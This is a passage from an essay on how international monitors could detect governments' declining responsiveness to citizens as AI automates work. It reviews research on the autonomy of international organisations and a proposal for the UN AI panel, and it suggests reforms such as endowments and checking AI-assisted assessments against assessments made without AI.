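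The correlation between the two scores was only 0.35. Lall then compared both with performance ratings from the governments of the UK, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark. Each extra point of autonomy in practice, on a scale of 0 to 6, was associated with a performance score about 0.11 higher on a scale of 0 to 1. An extra point of autonomy on paper was associated with a difference of 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

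Autonomy and performance might be linked because states give successful organisations more freedom. To test this, Lall used the technical difficulty of an organisation's work as an outside source of variation in autonomy, and the link held. The test assumes that technical difficulty affects performance only through autonomy, which Lall acknowledges nobody can verify.

Organisations with more autonomy in practice tended to have staff who did their own research, because governments find it harder to interfere in work they don't fully understand. They also had strong partners, such as NGOs, businesses and other international organisations. These partners had to do real work with the organisation, share its aims and have large resources compared with its own. Such partners can lobby ministers at home, publicise interference and replace lost funding.

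Lall illustrates this with two UN food agencies of about the same size. The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization gives its head the power to propose policy, but in practice committees of government delegates make the proposals, and 58% of its partnerships are purely symbolic. At the World Food Programme, staff do set the agenda. During the Cold War, they pushed through projects in Cuba, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal opposition from the United States, their largest donor.

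These findings support giving a monitor expert staff and strong allies, but they concern aid and development more than criticism of members. The ratings came from five governments that broadly agreed with one another, but their agreement would not reveal a shared dislike of embarrassing reports. The ILO was among the low performers, even though unions vote there. *The International Authority Database* also finds that organisations have relatively weak legal authority to monitor and enforce, compared with the other functions it covers.

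### A proposal for the UN panel

Lall helped to apply this research to AI. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a design while governments were still negotiating. Two groups would share the power that the UN later gave to a single panel of experts. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the experts and the annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none currently working for or receiving substantial pay from a government or company, would write the report. Four working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use in development, and each could include up to three people with ties to industry.

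Under the voting rules, a report would be harder to soften than under the consensus rule of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' words would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 of 40 states. Approving the report would also take 27 states, however, so 14 could withhold approval and bargain over the wording in private.

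The working groups would partly make up for this by publishing their own reports before the council voted on anything. These would appear every six months, along with special reports on subjects the groups' chairs chose. Anyone could then compare the experts' draft with the version governments approved. If governments deleted a paragraph on citizens' influence, the deletion would itself be evidence. Outsiders watching the IMF before 2008 would have found that kind of evidence useful.

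The proposal is also weak on this subject because Morse and colleagues want the panel's work to be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden". Whether citizens still have enough influence is partly a question of values, so a cautious chair might decide it falls outside the panel's work. The panel that the UN created has no council of governments to amend its text, so it avoids the problem of the 14 votes. But it also has no required sequence of drafts that would let outsiders see the experts soften a finding themselves.

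### Whether disempowerment would weaken these routes too

Of the sources outside government, unions are the most exposed to AI disempowerment. A union is strong when employers need its members, and a government that depends on wage taxes has much the same reason to heed those people. If AI removed the value of their work, unions would weaken and governments would lose that reason at about the same time. This would be a common-cause failure, because the ILO's union representatives would be independent of governments but affected by the same change.

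Union membership in OECD countries fell from about 30% of employees in 1985 to about 16% in 2018, before modern AI. Workers kept their 14 seats on the ILO's Governing Body throughout and would probably keep them in an automated economy, but Lall's results suggest that formal seats are a poor guide to power. The 2023 vote could be much harder to repeat if fewer governments cared what workers thought. Unions in countries that had not yet automated might still bring cases against those that had, as foreign unions did for workers in Qatar.

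NGOs depend on donors and on politicians' willingness to listen. Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights around the world, relied heavily on US government grants and had to cut staff after the government froze foreign aid in 2025. If AI pushed down wages, the public might give less, and the remaining large donors might be people who had grown rich from AI. Some of them would fund criticism of their own industry, but a monitor could not count on it.

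Lall (2023), in *How effective and accountable are international development organizations?*, studied 52 organisations and found that they were more likely to adopt ways for outsiders to check them, such as complaint procedures and independent evaluation, when dense international networks of campaigners put pressure on powerful member states. If powerful states could safely ignore campaigners, they would have less reason to create such procedures, though existing ones might survive.

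University research would probably weaken more slowly, because its basic costs are small and a foundation or a foreign research council could pay them. But governments fund universities partly because they need graduates, and they would need fewer as software took over graduates' jobs. V-Dem's country experts are mostly academics, so a country that closed its social science departments would be harder to rate. Fewer people would read about the scores if newspapers lost their income, but an unreported score could still be accurate, and a researcher or a rival government could find it later.

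Public complaints could even become more common, since people without jobs may have time to write them and AI can turn a villager's account into a competent legal submission. The more likely problem is that a committee with a few part-time members would receive thousands of well-written complaints a year and have to use AI to choose among them. The IOE (2017), which represents employers at the ILO, reported a sharp increase in representations years before AI could draft them.

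### Reforms to adopt early

These weaknesses argue for changing the official bodies while unions, campaigners and universities can still press for it.

Funding is the simplest thing to change. A monitoring team that costs $5 million a year could run indefinitely on an endowment of about $125 million if it spent 4% of the fund annually. Six-year grants with staggered end dates would cost donors less at the start and still give the team warning of a cut. Both arrangements would also protect a team that did poor work, so they need an outside evaluation with published results. An endowment that held shares in AI companies might earn more as automation grew, but the team would be reporting on companies it had invested in.

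A mandate to examine how governments respond to citizens would matter more than secure funding, because a well-funded body still would not study a subject it was never asked to study. The wording could borrow from the Aarhus Convention. For each major consultation, a government would publish what people asked for, what it decided and why, and reviewers would check a sample against the original replies. The mandate should also cover decisions taken without consultation, or governments could improve their record by consulting less. Governments might accept this more readily than a general inquiry into their democracy, and over time the answers would give later reviewers the baseline they need.

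Organisations other than governments should be able to start a review. The ILO shows that this can work and that governments will tolerate it. To limit the number of complaints, the rules could require three organisations from different sectors to ask together. Some of these could be foreign, because the countries that most need a review might have few independent groups left. Companies would also use the procedure, perhaps to harass governments that were regulating them, so the monitor would have to publish who requested each review and who funded them.

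Choosing reviewers from states at different stages of AI adoption would reduce the chance that the whole team shared a blind spot. A team of three could include one person from a country that had automated the service under review, one from a country that was automating it and one from a country where people still ran it. But the countries furthest behind are often poor, and countries that had received more Chinese development finance gave China milder reviews at the UN. The monitor should therefore pay reviewers from a common fund. It could also copy the ILO committee that hears freedom-of-association cases, which bars nationals of the accused state from its deliberations and withholds the case documents from them, according to rules in an ICJ file (2023).

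Disclosing AI use would take very little effort. Each report would list the model and version, the tasks the model did, and whether it chose any evidence. A reader could then notice that ten apparently independent reports had all used one company's model to select their sources, though disclosure would not correct any mistakes.

A monitor could find some of the mistakes by assessing a random sample of countries twice, once with AI and once without. If AI causes reviewers to miss an important loss of influence in 15% of assessments, and a team working without it would catch every one, then repeating five assessments would reveal at least one miss about 56% of the time, and repeating 12 would do so about 86% of the time. The second team would have to read the citizens' original replies, because relying on a ministry's AI-written summary would let AI influence the second assessment too. Repeating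 assessments would be slow and expensive, and managers would be tempted to stop after a few years without finding a miss. But it would also keep some staff in practice at judging a country without AI, which they would need to do if the models proved unreliable.

### What independence costs

A government can withhold data from a body it does not control, and it can ignore the body's reports. In the earlier illustration, a body that seldom reported what it found detected the change about 13% of the time. If an independent body interpreted the evidence equally well and reported 90% of the time, but had only a 30% chance of observing anything because governments withheld data, it would detect the change about 22% of the time. Under these assumptions, the independent body does better as long as its chance of observing stays above about 18%.

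Access can be very useful. The ILO gave up the threat of a commission of inquiry in Qatar and gained an office in Doha, which has helped with cases involving more than 11,000 workers. A commission might have produced a harsher report and then left. The drawback was that the ILO closed the complaint nearly three years before Qatar passed the law that let workers change jobs freely.

Governments also give a monitor authority. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that they see a body as legitimate when it represents different national circumstances and responds to their priorities, and that experts cut off from governments may produce findings that policymakers cannot use. Morse and colleagues likewise expect states' support to make a report better known and more influential. Governments can also hold experts to rules. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all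 member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on how experts prepare reports. The UN's AI panel started without agreed procedures because governments could not settle on them, which partly explains critics' complaints about undisclosed interests.

These are good reasons to involve governments in setting a monitor's rules and answering its questions, but weaker reasons to let them approve a finding about their own citizens' influence. A climate report needs governments' agreement because governments have to act on it. Voters, unions, judges and other states are the most likely to act on a finding of disempowerment, and a government that no longer needed its citizens would be a poor judge of whether they should hear it. The monitor could let such a government reply publicly in the footnotes that Morse and colleagues propose, without letting it amend the text.

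Refusals are harder to deal with, since no monitor can force a ministry to open its files. But a monitor that asks every government the same 30 questions each year can publish which ones each government did not answer. If a country answered 28 in 2028 and 11 in 2034, reviewers would not know what had happened inside its ministries, but they could use the unanswered questions to decide where to send the next team and what to ask former officials.
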